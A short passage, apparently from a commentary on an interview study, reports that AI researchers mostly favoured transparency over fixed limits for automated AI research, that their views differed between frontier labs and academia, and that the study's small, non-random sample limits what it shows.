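These doubts are mostly about regulators rather than alignment. The paper reports that almost all participants favoured transparency measures, although its detailed results mention only five who clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits. Views also varied by employer. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

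The sample was small and not random. Only 25 of 182 invited researchers agreed to talk, and ten of those 25 came through personal contacts or recommendations. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's report of rapid growth in automated research, so some participants may since have changed their minds about the danger and the rules.
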